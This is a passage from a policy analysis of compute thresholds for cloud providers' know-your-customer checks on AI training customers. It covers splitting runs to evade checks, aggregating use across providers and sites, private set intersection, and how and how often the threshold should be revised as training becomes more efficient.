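| Microsoft's data centre near Atlanta | 9.6×10^27 |

Epoch AI estimates that the Atlanta site has the computing power of 769,000 H100s, so the whole site could perform 10^26 operations in about four days.

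The largest users are far above any threshold under discussion, but DeepSeek's cluster falls between 10^25 and 10^26, where most proposals would put the threshold. An ordinary business with a few thousand chips would fall there too. Four clusters are too few to show how many customers are in that range. Counting a whole group's compute instead of one company's, or compute from two providers instead of one, can determine whether anyone checks those customers.

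### What happened to the $10,000 bank rule

Banks have faced this problem for half a century. A 1972 rule requires American banks to report cash transactions of more than $10,000 in one day. Regulators did not enforce it for over a decade, and many banks ignored it. In 1985 the Bank of Boston received a $500,000 penalty, and reporting rose sharply. Evasion also rose, according to Egan and Heim. Customers split their cash into smaller amounts and spread it over several accounts or days, a practice called structuring.

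The law now requires a bank to add together cash transactions when it knows they are for the same person on the same day. Banks must also report suspicious patterns, even if every payment is under $10,000. Congress made structuring a crime in 1986, so someone who divides a deposit to avoid a report can be guilty even if the money came from honest work. (Egan and Heim date the offence to the PATRIOT Act of 2001, which extended it.)

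Regulators did not raise the $10,000 figure with inflation. By 2023 it took about $73,000 to buy what $10,000 had bought in 1972, so the rule covered much smaller transactions, in real terms, than it did at first.

A compute rule could copy all of these measures. Making it an offence to split a job to avoid a check would be especially useful, because a prosecutor would not have to prove that the model was dangerous. This offence would do little to deter a foreign military institute, but it might deter an American reseller or contractor from helping one.

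Splitting a training run into ten parts is also harder than splitting a $10,000 deposit into ten of $1,000, because the parts of the run have to keep exchanging results. These exchanges slow the work and create network traffic that a provider can measure.

### Customers with several providers

A provider can add up a customer's use across its own data centres fairly easily, since it has all the records. When the customer also rents from other providers, no single company has records of all their use.

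Heim and colleagues argued in 2024 that a high threshold would discourage customers from spreading a run across providers. A new generation of models usually takes about ten times as much compute as the last. If the threshold is just above the compute used to train today's models, a customer training a next-generation model would need more than ten providers to stay below it at each one. Few providers have enough chips, and arranging this unnoticed would be very difficult.

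The argument is sound for a run of 10^27 operations and a threshold of 10^26, but much weaker for the example developers. If the large developer split its 2×10^26 operations evenly across three providers, the amount at each would fall below a threshold of 10^26. The same is true of the efficient developer's 6×10^25 operations and a threshold of 3×10^25. Many companies use three cloud providers for ordinary business reasons.

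Recording a cluster's speed as well as its total operations helps providers identify customers who move from one provider to another. A provider could check any customer whose cluster is fast enough to reach the threshold within 90 days, even if the customer leaves after a month. Speed is less informative when a customer uses several providers at once, because each provider sees only its own, smaller cluster.

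To detect training spread across clusters, Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025), in *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, suggest monitoring how much data a cluster exchanges with outside addresses. They think this will be difficult unless providers share information, partly because newer training methods need so little communication. For example, contributors on several continents trained INTELLECT-1, a model with 10 billion parameters, while exchanging updates only once every 38 minutes.

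### Sharing information without breaking antitrust law

Antitrust law limits what competing cloud companies can tell each other. If Amazon and Microsoft exchanged lists of their largest AI customers, they could use the lists to divide up the market or avoid undercutting each other's prices. Egan and Heim want the Commerce Department to work with the two antitrust authorities, the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission, on guidance about what providers may share. They cite a precedent from 2014, when both authorities said that a well-designed scheme for sharing information on cyber threats was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. Congress could also pass a law to protect the sharing.

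Providers could report to a government agency, which would add up the totals, so they would not need to talk to each other. If each provider reported every customer that used more than a tenth of the threshold, a customer who stayed below that level everywhere would need more than ten providers to reach the threshold. The argument about ten providers would then hold for a run of any size. With a threshold of 3×10^25, though, the reporting level would be 3×10^24, or about 240 H100s running for a year, so the agency would receive the names of many harmless businesses. Some of them would object to the government keeping a list of who rents AI chips.

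Private set intersection, which Egan and Heim mention as an option, would reveal much less. It lets two providers find the names on both their lists without showing each other the rest. In one common version, each provider scrambles the names with its own secret number, and the result is the same whichever provider goes first.

Here is an example with very small numbers. The first provider's customers are Alder and Birch, and the second's are Birch and Dogwood. Both providers use the same public method to turn names into numbers, which gives Alder 2, Birch 5 and Dogwood 6. The first provider's secret number is 3 and the second's is 7. A provider scrambles a value by raising it to the power of the provider's secret number, dividing the result by 23 and keeping the remainder.

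| Customer | Listed by | After the first scramble | After both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alder | First provider | 2^3 → 8 | 8^7 → 12 |
| Birch | First provider | 5^3 → 10 | 10^7 → **14** |
| Birch | Second provider | 5^7 → 17 | 17^3 → **14** |
| Dogwood | Second provider | 6^7 → 3 | 3^3 → 4 |

Each provider scrambles its own list, sends it to the other for the second scramble, and compares the results. The two 14s match, so both providers learn that Birch is on both lists. The first provider sees only a scrambled value for Dogwood, and the second sees only a scrambled value for Alder. Anyone could unscramble numbers this small, but real systems use numbers so large that unscrambling them is impractical.

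The providers can then add up Birch's use. If Birch performed 2×10^25 operations with the first provider and 1.5×10^25 with the second, the total of 3.5×10^25 is above a threshold of 3×10^25, although neither provider's figure is above it alone.

The method finds only exact matches. If Birch rents from the second provider through a subsidiary with a different name, the numbers will differ and the method won't link the two accounts. Providers would therefore have to trace ownership first and enter a standard identifier for the controlling company, such as its tax number. The method also carries a commercial risk, because each provider learns which of its customers also use a competitor. Sending the matches to a regulator instead of the providers would reduce that risk.

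### Training across several sites

When Egan and Heim wrote their proposal, they expected developers to want one large cluster with very fast connections. If so, a rule could have measured compute one data centre at a time without missing much. President Biden's executive order did this. It required companies to report clusters of machines in a single data centre, joined by connections of more than 100 gigabits per second, if they could exceed 10^20 operations per second. Two linked sites with 60,000 H100s each would both have fallen below that limit, though together they exceeded it.

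The largest developers no longer keep every run in one place. Lockwood's *multicluster training* collects company statements that Google trained its first Gemini models across multiple sites and that OpenAI used several clusters for GPT-4.5. In October 2025 Microsoft opened its Atlanta data centre and connected it to one in Wisconsin over dedicated fibre-optic cables, so that both could work on one training job. According to its *From Wisconsin to Atlanta*, Microsoft spread the work out because of the availability of land and power. Microsoft's *Infinite scale* (2025) adds that the network can also move fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and synthetic data generation between sites.

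Microsoft's approach requires a very expensive network. In conventional training, each group of chips works on its own share of the data, and all the groups combine their results after every step, so a slow connection delays every chip. Google DeepMind's DiLoCo method needs much less communication. Each site trains its own copy of the model for many steps, then sends the others a summary of how its parameters have changed. In a newer version, a central program merges updates from whichever sites are ready, so the sites don't wait for each other.

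Douillard (2026) reports in *Decoupled DiLoCo* that the team trained a 12-billion-parameter model across four US regions, using connections of 2 to 5 gigabits per second, which existing links between data centres can often provide. Models trained this way averaged 64.1 percent on a set of benchmarks, compared with 64.4 percent for conventional training. The result is strong, but a 12-billion-parameter model is small by current standards. The technical paper, *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026), explains that the real experiments used thousands of chips and the results for millions of chips come from simulations.

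Volunteers have also trained models over the ordinary internet, with nobody controlling all the hardware. Kryś and colleagues call this decentralised training, to distinguish it from one company training across several sites. *Agora* (2026), a paper from the start-up Pluralis Research, describes a model with 8.6 billion parameters that 330 contributors trained in 40 days, mostly on consumer graphics chips. They achieved 63 percent of the efficiency of a conventional H100 cluster. Training on 500 billion tokens took about 2.6×10^22 operations, more than the military-linked institute needs. At the same rate, 10^25 operations would take about 42 years.

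A larger project produced *Covenant-72B* (2026), a model with 72 billion parameters that is broadly competitive with models of similar size trained on conventional clusters. Training a model of that size takes about 4.3×10^23 operations per trillion tokens, so reaching even 10^25 operations would take 23 trillion tokens.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites a critic, Mueller, who argues that AI compute is just distributed computing and that governing it would require controlling all distributed computing, which is unrealistic at best. This objection is already serious for a threshold of 10^22 but premature for one of 10^25 or more, since nobody has shown that volunteers can assemble that much compute. Kryś and colleagues point out that the new methods change where developers can do the computing but don't reduce how much they need.

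The November 2026 rule adds up compute across "linked data centers", but it is unclear whether that would include two independently run sites that exchange an update every half hour. A rental rule can avoid this question by adding up each customer's compute regardless of location, provided that someone combines the records of different providers.

The same applies to inference, which is even easier to divide. *Beyond Training* (2026) warns that many small deployments in different places could together use as much compute as one very large one, while each stays too small to attract attention.

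### Companies that train on their own chips

A check on rentals doesn't cover a company that owns its data centres, as Google and Meta do. It can also cover only part of the computing at a single site. Epoch AI believes that Microsoft owns the chips at the Atlanta data centre and that OpenAI and Microsoft probably both use them. OpenAI's share would count as a rental, but a model that Microsoft trained there for itself would not.

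Egan and Heim suggest that the scheme could also cover in-house computing, with large technology companies keeping similar records of their own use. They think the government would probably need a new executive order to require this. Heim and colleagues warn that when a company reports on itself, there is no independent provider to contradict it. Close partners such as OpenAI and Microsoft, or Anthropic and Amazon, may also share an interest in understating what they do. Heim and colleagues suggest rewards for whistleblowers, direct inspections and a register of who buys advanced chips.

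This gap matters less for an identity check because the government already knows who Google and Meta are. It lacks information about their training runs, but laws that apply to developers directly, such as California's SB 53, cover those runs whether the company rents or owns its chips. For less familiar owners, the chip seller is best placed to ask who the buyer is.

A company that uses its own chips as well as rented ones is easier to miss. If the efficient developer performed 4×10^25 of its 6×10^25 operations on its own chips and rented the rest, its provider would see only 2×10^25. The provider could ask about the developer's other computing when signing the contract. It could then partly check the answer by looking for large, regular flows of data between the rented cluster and another data centre.

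## How the threshold would be revised

Egan and Heim expected any threshold to go out of date. More efficient training methods reduce the compute needed to train a dangerous model, which is a reason to lower the threshold. A higher threshold may be enough as governments and companies get better at coping with dangerous models. Egan and Heim wanted officials to weigh both developments, along with changes in geopolitical risk, but did not say how often to review the threshold, on what evidence, or how far to move it.

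### What pushes the number up or down

Suppose training methods improve by a factor of *a* each year, so that a developer needs only 1/*a* as much compute to reach the same capability. A threshold that keeps catching that capability after *t* years is:

T(t) = T(0) / a^t

If methods improve threefold a year, a threshold of 10^26 operations has to fall to 3.3×10^25 after one year and 1.1×10^25 after two. If they improve sixfold a year, it has to fall to 1.7×10^25 and then to 2.8×10^24, which is less compute than was used to train DeepSeek-V3.

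The same formula can account for better defences. If society learns each year to cope with models that would take *d* times as much compute to train if methods stayed the same, the threshold becomes T(0) × (d/a)^t. With *d* at 2 and *a* at 3, it falls by a third each year. It stays constant only if defences improve as fast as training methods, and Egan and Heim offer no way to measure *d*. Better defences are also a weaker reason to relax a customer check than to relax a ban. A country whose banks could withstand AI-written cyberattacks might let more people train powerful models, but its government would still want to know who they were.

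According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, training compute for the most compute-intensive models has grown about fivefold a year, and would grow roughly 3,000-fold by 2030 if the trend continued. A threshold defined as a share of the largest training run's compute grows at the same rate. The table starts both kinds of threshold at 5×10^25, a tenth of a largest run of 5×10^26.

| What the threshold follows | Now | After one year | After two years |
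|---|---|---|---|
| The same capability, methods improving threefold a year | 5×10^25 | 1.7×10^25 | 5.6×10^24 |
| The same capability, methods improving sixfold a year | 5×10^25 | 8.3×10^24 | 1.4×10^24 |
| A tenth of the largest run, growing fivefold a year | 5×10^25 | 2.5×10^26 | 1.25×10^27 |

After two years, the rising threshold is more than 200 times the falling one, even at the slower rate of progress. The threshold can rise if a government wants to know who is building the most advanced models of the day, but it has to fall if the government wants to know about everyone who could build something as dangerous as today's models. The military aim requires a falling threshold, because a model that helps an army find software flaws can still do so after a better model comes out. A falling threshold would also cover every frontier developer, so it could serve both aims, but it would require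 checking more customers every year.

For the military aim, a limit on rented training compute might have worked only in a narrow range, from 2.6×10^25 to 6×10^25 operations. At a threefold yearly rate of progress, the top of that range drops below the bottom in about nine months, even if no Chinese company acquires another chip.

### Estimating the rate of progress

Nobody can observe *a* directly, so researchers infer it from models that developers have already trained. Ho and colleagues started from their common scale of capability and assumed that, for models built with the same methods, capability rises with the logarithm of training compute:

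capability = k × ln(compute) + b

Here *k* is how much extra capability a developer gets from extra compute, and *b* is the quality of the methods. The estimate of *k* comes from three generations of Meta's Llama models, because Meta trained several sizes in each generation with one recipe. The average was 0.168. Among the most capable models, *b* rose by about 0.297 a year. A developer using old methods would have needed e^(0.297/0.168), or about six, times as much compute to match one year's gain.

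This estimate is sensitive to *k* because *k* is in the denominator of an exponent. The rate is 4 when estimated from the second Llama generation alone and 20 when estimated from the Llama 3.1 models, and the full range of uncertainty is 1 to 50. After one year, a threshold of 10^26 could therefore need to be anywhere from 2×10^24 to 10^26, a range that includes nearly every level proposed for frontier models.

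Ho and colleagues also looked at the models with the best methods, whether or not those models were the most capable, and found a faster rate of about 9, with a range of 3 to 40. This figure seems more relevant to a customer check, because a provider is most likely to miss an unusually efficient customer.

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, retrained small models with and without particular innovations. Most of the innovations saved less than half the compute. The large gains came from switching from LSTMs, an older language model design, to transformers, the design behind today's models, and from dividing compute better between parameters and data. The benefits of both changes grow with scale. Transformers were about 8 times as efficient as LSTMs at a modest level of performance and 29 times as efficient at a higher one. Adding up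 the gains and extrapolating to 2023 compute levels gave an average efficiency gain of 2.1-fold a year since 2012.

| Estimate | Yearly gain | Where 10^26 should be after one year |
|---|---|---|
| Gundlach and colleagues, 2012 to 2023 | 2.1 | 4.8×10^25 |
| An earlier study led by Ho, 2012 to 2023 | 2.8 | 3.5×10^25 |
| Ho and colleagues, most capable models | 6 | 1.7×10^25 |
| Ho and colleagues, most efficient models | 9 | 1.1×10^25 |

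The largest transformer that Gundlach and colleagues trained had 29 million parameters, so their figures for large models depend on a long extrapolation. They also left out reinforcement learning. But if they are right that efficiency gains grow with scale, a regulator can't apply the same rate of reduction to every threshold. Cutting a frontier threshold sixfold a year might be reasonable, while cutting a 10^22 threshold at that rate would be far too fast.

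In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson (2026) uses made-up numbers to illustrate how an algorithm's efficiency gain can grow with scale. A mixture-of-experts design might make training 1.1 times as efficient at 10^20 operations and 4 times as efficient at 10^25.

Measured efficiency gains also depend on the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that a series of ever-larger mixture-of-experts models gains 63 percent a year in efficiency compared with LSTMs, but nothing compared with ordinary transformers. For a threshold, the sensible baseline is a frontier model from the previous year, which can be used to estimate how much compute a developer would need to match it now. AI companies probably know this figure. Davidson guesses that they measure their own progress every few months, and wants them to publish the results.

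For now, comparing individual pairs of models gives a rough check on how quickly training becomes more efficient. Outsiders estimate that training GPT-4 took about 2×10^25 operations. DeepSeek-V3 came out 21 months later, was clearly better, and took about a sixth as many, which implies that efficiency improved at least 2.8-fold a year. However, GPT-4's true figure is secret, and DeepSeek-V3 was trained partly on outputs from another DeepSeek model.

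A threefold annual rate looks like a fair planning assumption, with sixfold as a test of what happens if it is wrong. Heim and Egan supported a threshold of 10^26 in December 2023. Three years at a threefold rate would lower that to 3.7×10^24, and even the slowest estimate in the table would lower it to about 1.1×10^25, which is close to Anthropic's proposal of 10^25. This comparison treats the 2023 threshold as somewhat better founded than it was, because no known model had reached 10^26 by then and nobody knew how dangerous such a model would be.

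### Jumps, reinforcement learning and inference

The formula assumes steady progress, but some improvements come suddenly. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the shift to reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, was equivalent to a tenfold increase in pre-training compute. A regulator lowering its threshold threefold a year would have taken about two years to catch up.

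Much of that gain comes from reinforcement learning and is not captured by measures of pre-training. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* reports Kaplan's figures for three successive models, Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet. The models had almost identical pre-training loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's internal capability index. OpenAI's reasoning model o3 scored 149 on the same index, while GPT-4.5 scored 137 despite its lower pre-training loss. Test conditions varied, so small differences mean little, but a regulator that relied on pre-training loss alone would have seen no reason to revise its threshold.

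Progress may also be speeding up. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which uses the method of Ho and colleagues, has grown almost twice as fast since April 2024 as in the two years before. In November 2026 METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, found that Anthropic was developing its AI about twice as quickly as a year earlier, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026).

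If that speed-up came entirely from better training methods, a company would now make two years' progress in one, and the yearly factor would be squared, from 3 to 9 or from 6 to 36. The finding doesn't establish that it did, since a company can also develop models faster by using more compute or by wasting less of its researchers' time. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) also explains that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR considered most informative, and that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations.

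nostalgebraist (2024), in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a running thread on LessWrong, responded to METR's findings with a less dramatic explanation. OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when it began training reasoning models on a large scale, and Anthropic's did the same in late 2025. On this view, each company had one speed-up from the same invention and then returned to a steady pace. The disagreement matters for a threshold. After a one-off gain, a regulator should make one large cut and go back to its usual schedule. If progress keeps accelerating, each cut has to be bigger than the last.

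Developers can also get more from a model after training by giving it more compute to answer each question. *Beyond Training* suggests that a capability that would normally need 10^26 operations of training might need only 10^24 if the model produces many answers or reasons for longer, though these figures are illustrative, not measured. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) treats the problem as serious but notes that many of these techniques stop helping after a while, so someone who ran a GPT-4-level model with 100,000 times the usual inference compute might be unable to make good use of most of it. One remedy it considers is a second, smaller training threshold alongside 10^26.

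A provider that counts all of a customer's rented compute can identify some customers that would be missed under laws that count only training compute. For example, a customer that trains a model with 10^24 operations and then uses 10^26 to run it would cross any threshold under discussion, as long as it did both with the same provider.

### Who could change the number

A well-chosen threshold is of little use if regulators cannot adopt it in time. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) recommends giving regulators the power to revise thresholds quickly. It suggests using tests of models' capabilities to calibrate the threshold, but not to replace it, because tests cannot account for every risk.

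| Procedure | Who decides | On what data | How fast | Used so far? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU delegated act | European Commission, unless Parliament or Council objects | Changes in algorithms and hardware | Three to six months once the Commission has adopted the act | Not by September 2026 |
| California's annual review | Department of Technology recommends, legislature decides | Research, standards and outside advice | Usually many months | First recommendations due by 1 January 2027 |
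| US agency rule with public comment | An agency such as BIS | The agency's evidence and public comments | A year or more, or at once for an interim final rule | Yes, for export controls |
| Automatic indexing | Whoever writes the formula | A published statistic | On a fixed date | Not for a threshold now in force |
| Expiry date | The body that has to renew the number | Whatever the renewal requires | On a fixed date | Not for the EU's or California's threshold |
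| Designation below the threshold | An agency, case by case | Tests, number of users or intelligence | Potentially days | Yes, for chip exports |

The European Commission has broad power to revise the threshold in the EU's AI Act. Article 51, as reproduced on ai-act-law.eu, requires the Commission to amend it when necessary to "reflect the state of the art", and mentions algorithmic improvements and more efficient hardware. The wording doesn't settle whether the threshold should rise or fall. More efficient algorithms are a reason to lower the threshold, but if the state of the art means the best current models, the growth of training runs is a reason to raise it.

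The power has also proved hard to use. In February 2026, LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) reported that the Commission planned to review the compute threshold that year, but that work on the criteria for systemic risk was not a priority. Two months later, Bertuzzi's *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026) reported that experts and EU governments had urged an update but the Commission had not committed to one. Bertuzzi expected tens of models to pass the threshold in the following months. In September, *Beyond Training* still gave the EU's threshold as 10^25.

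In California, the Department of Technology can recommend a new definition of a frontier model, but only the legislature can change the law. Legislators introduced Assembly Bill 1, with a threshold of 10^25, less than a month before the department's first recommendations were due. A legislature can therefore act without waiting for its experts, though the bill still has to pass.

BIS, the US export control agency, can move faster when it takes comments after issuing a rule, as it did with its November 2026 limit. But it doesn't always act quickly, and it took about a year to change the technical limits that had allowed Nvidia to sell the H800 in China. Skipping prior comment makes mistakes more likely, but they matter less for a customer check than for a ban, because a company wrongly covered by the check can carry on working once it has filled in the forms.

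Automatic indexing would avoid an argument over each revision. The $10,000 bank threshold isn't indexed, so inflation has reduced its real value. BIS tried a version of indexing in the Diffusion Rule, whose limit for closed models would have moved with the best open-weight models. But algorithmic progress, unlike inflation, has no official statistic. If a law lowered the threshold threefold a year while algorithms improved sixfold a year, the threshold would be four times too high after two years. If algorithms improved only twofold a year, it would be less than half what it should be.

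An expiry date forces a decision, but it can also leave a gap in the rules. The main US export-control law lapsed in 1994, and for most of the next 24 years presidents kept the controls going with emergency powers. A safer version would keep the rule in force and let only the threshold expire. If the agency did not renew it within a year, the threshold would drop to a third of its previous level, so a delay would create extra paperwork rather than letting customers go unchecked.

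Designation is the best answer to a sudden jump. The European Commission can designate an individual model that falls below the threshold. BIS can tell a company by letter that it needs a licence for a particular product or customer. In August 2022 the US government used this power to restrict Nvidia's sales of A100 and H100 chips to China, weeks before it published a general rule. A similar letter could require a cloud provider to check a named customer at once. Such a letter works only for customers the government already knows about, so it can't replace a general threshold.

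### A six-month review

The Commerce Department, where Egan and Heim wanted to put the scheme, could combine these procedures by reviewing the know-your-customer threshold every six months and changing it by an interim final rule.

The interval follows from the rate of progress. Let *m* be the compute of the most efficient known frontier model divided by the threshold. The threshold starts to miss equally capable models after:

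years until the first miss = ln(m) / ln(a)

The efficient developer's 6×10^25 operations are twice the threshold of 3×10^25 that sorted the example customers correctly. If efficiency improves threefold a year, that threshold lasts less than eight months, and if it improves sixfold, less than five. An annual review would come too late in both cases. To last six months at the sixfold rate, the threshold has to be set about 2.45 times lower than the most efficient frontier model's compute.

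For each review, the department would collect data from three groups. Providers would report how many customers fell into each band of total use, for example from 10^25 to 3×10^25, without naming those below the threshold. Frontier developers would report in confidence how much compute each new model took. A government testing body would measure the capabilities of new models, including open-weight ones and those that companies trained on their own chips.

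Developers could also help by disclosing how they divide their compute. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes publishing this, along with measures of how much AI research is done by AI systems and how well people oversee those systems. With compute breakdowns from several companies, the department could replace Egan and Heim's rough multiple for converting training compute into total use.

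To look for models that the checks missed, the department would choose a reference model that it considers worth knowing about and list every new model that matches it. If any of their developers rented compute and stayed below the threshold, the threshold would be too high. The department would also compare the number of customers just below the threshold with the number just above. If there were forty customers between 90 and 100 percent of the threshold and only five between 100 and 110 percent, that would suggest some were splitting their work to stay below it.

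To look for over-capture, it would count the checked customers who had not trained a frontier model and had no military link. The investor David Sacks, who has advised President Trump on AI, raised this concern in October 2026 about a draft federal bill with a threshold of 10^25. He warned that it would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley", according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026).

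Falling prices lend some support to the warning. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) cites an estimate that hardware performance per dollar grows about 1.3-fold a year. If rental prices fall at the same rate, 10^25 operations, which cost $35 million in late 2023, cost about $16 million now and will cost less than $6 million by late 2030, a price many start-ups could afford.

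But a customer check is a much smaller burden than a safety law. Suppose a full check costs $10,000 and a lower threshold adds 300 harmless customers. Checking them all would cost $3 million, less than a fifth of what the retailer's single training run would cost now. So when the two tests conflict, the department should lower the threshold first and then look for simple exemptions.

Some events should trigger an early review:

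- A model trained with less compute than the threshold matches the reference model.
- A developer discloses figures that differ from earlier estimates by a factor of three or more.
- Someone causes serious harm with a model whose developer rented compute and avoided a check.
- A capability index shows a sudden acceleration.
- Developers adopt a new number format that changes how many operations a chip-hour contains.

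The fourth event should prompt questions before any change to the threshold. In simulations, Ho and colleagues could usually detect a doubling in the speed of progress within two or three months, but when nothing had changed, their method still raised a false alarm in 38 percent of cases on average. The fifth event is a reason to revise the counting rules along with the threshold, as *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) recommends. If most customers moved from 16-bit to 8-bit numbers and providers kept their old assumptions, the threshold would in effect double without anyone deciding to raise it.

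The low trigger for customers with military links would need a different review. It depends on who the customer is, so officials would update the list of organisations instead of using the formula.

### The review applied to 2026

Suppose the scheme had entered 2026 with a threshold of 10^26 operations for a training run. At the January review, public estimates put Claude Opus 4 at about 3×10^26. Dividing by 2.45 gives 1.2×10^26, so a department relying on those estimates would have kept the threshold where it was. That would probably have been a mistake, because Nesov's revised guess for the same model is 7.3×10^25, which gives a threshold of about 3×10^25. Confidential reports from developers would have let the department avoid this mistake.

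In June Anthropic began recommending a threshold of 10^25. A regulator shouldn't adopt a number just because one company suggests it, especially when that company competes with others the rule would cover. But Anthropic had unpublished figures for its own training compute, so the July review should have included a request for them.

Two more warnings came in the autumn. The September finding about the cyber skills of Zhipu's newest model would have triggered an early review if the department had found that Zhipu used less than 10^26 operations. It would not have counted as a miss if Zhipu trained the model on its own Huawei chips, since no American provider had a customer to check. Given the redactions and the rival explanation, METR's November report justified asking Anthropic and OpenAI how much compute they now needed to match their models of a year earlier, but not making a particular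 cut to the threshold.

Anthropic's disclosure on 4 December would have forced a decision on whether to revise the threshold. According to IT之家, McCandlish acknowledged that publishing the information had a competitive downside but said the subject had become too important to keep secret. Other companies may choose not to publish, which is another reason to require confidential reports.

The disclosure does not give a figure for each model, so we use the efficient developer's 6×10^25 as the lowest compute behind a frontier model. Dividing by 2.45 gives a threshold of about 2.4×10^25 for a training run. A provider sees a customer's total use, which Egan and Heim estimate is at least twice the compute of the training run, so the provider's threshold would be 4.8×10^25. We test this threshold on the example customers in the next table, using the lowest likely total for the developers and the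 highest for the retailer and the institute.

| Customer | Training run | Total use | Result at 4.8×10^25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large developer | 2×10^26 | 4×10^26 | Checked |
| Efficient developer, now | 6×10^25 | 1.2×10^26 | Checked |
| Efficient developer, after six months of sixfold progress | 2.45×10^25 | 4.9×10^25 | Checked, narrowly |
| Retailer | 10^25 | 4×10^25 | Left alone |
| Military-linked institute | 10^22 | 4×10^22 | Depends on the identity trigger |

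The threshold works, but the margin is small. If the retailer also ran its recommendation system on the same account, it could easily pass 4.8×10^25. An efficient developer that ran its experiments on its own chips and rented only for the final run would fall below the threshold within two months at a sixfold rate.

Later reviews would be harder. If training efficiency improved sixfold a year, the efficient developer could train an equally capable model with the retailer's 10^25 operations after one year. At a threefold rate this would take about 20 months, and at the 2.1-fold rate of Gundlach and colleagues about two and a half years. From then on, any compute threshold that covered the developer would also cover the retailer. The department would have to exempt recommendation systems by purpose, as BIS did in November, or accept the burden of checking the retailer.
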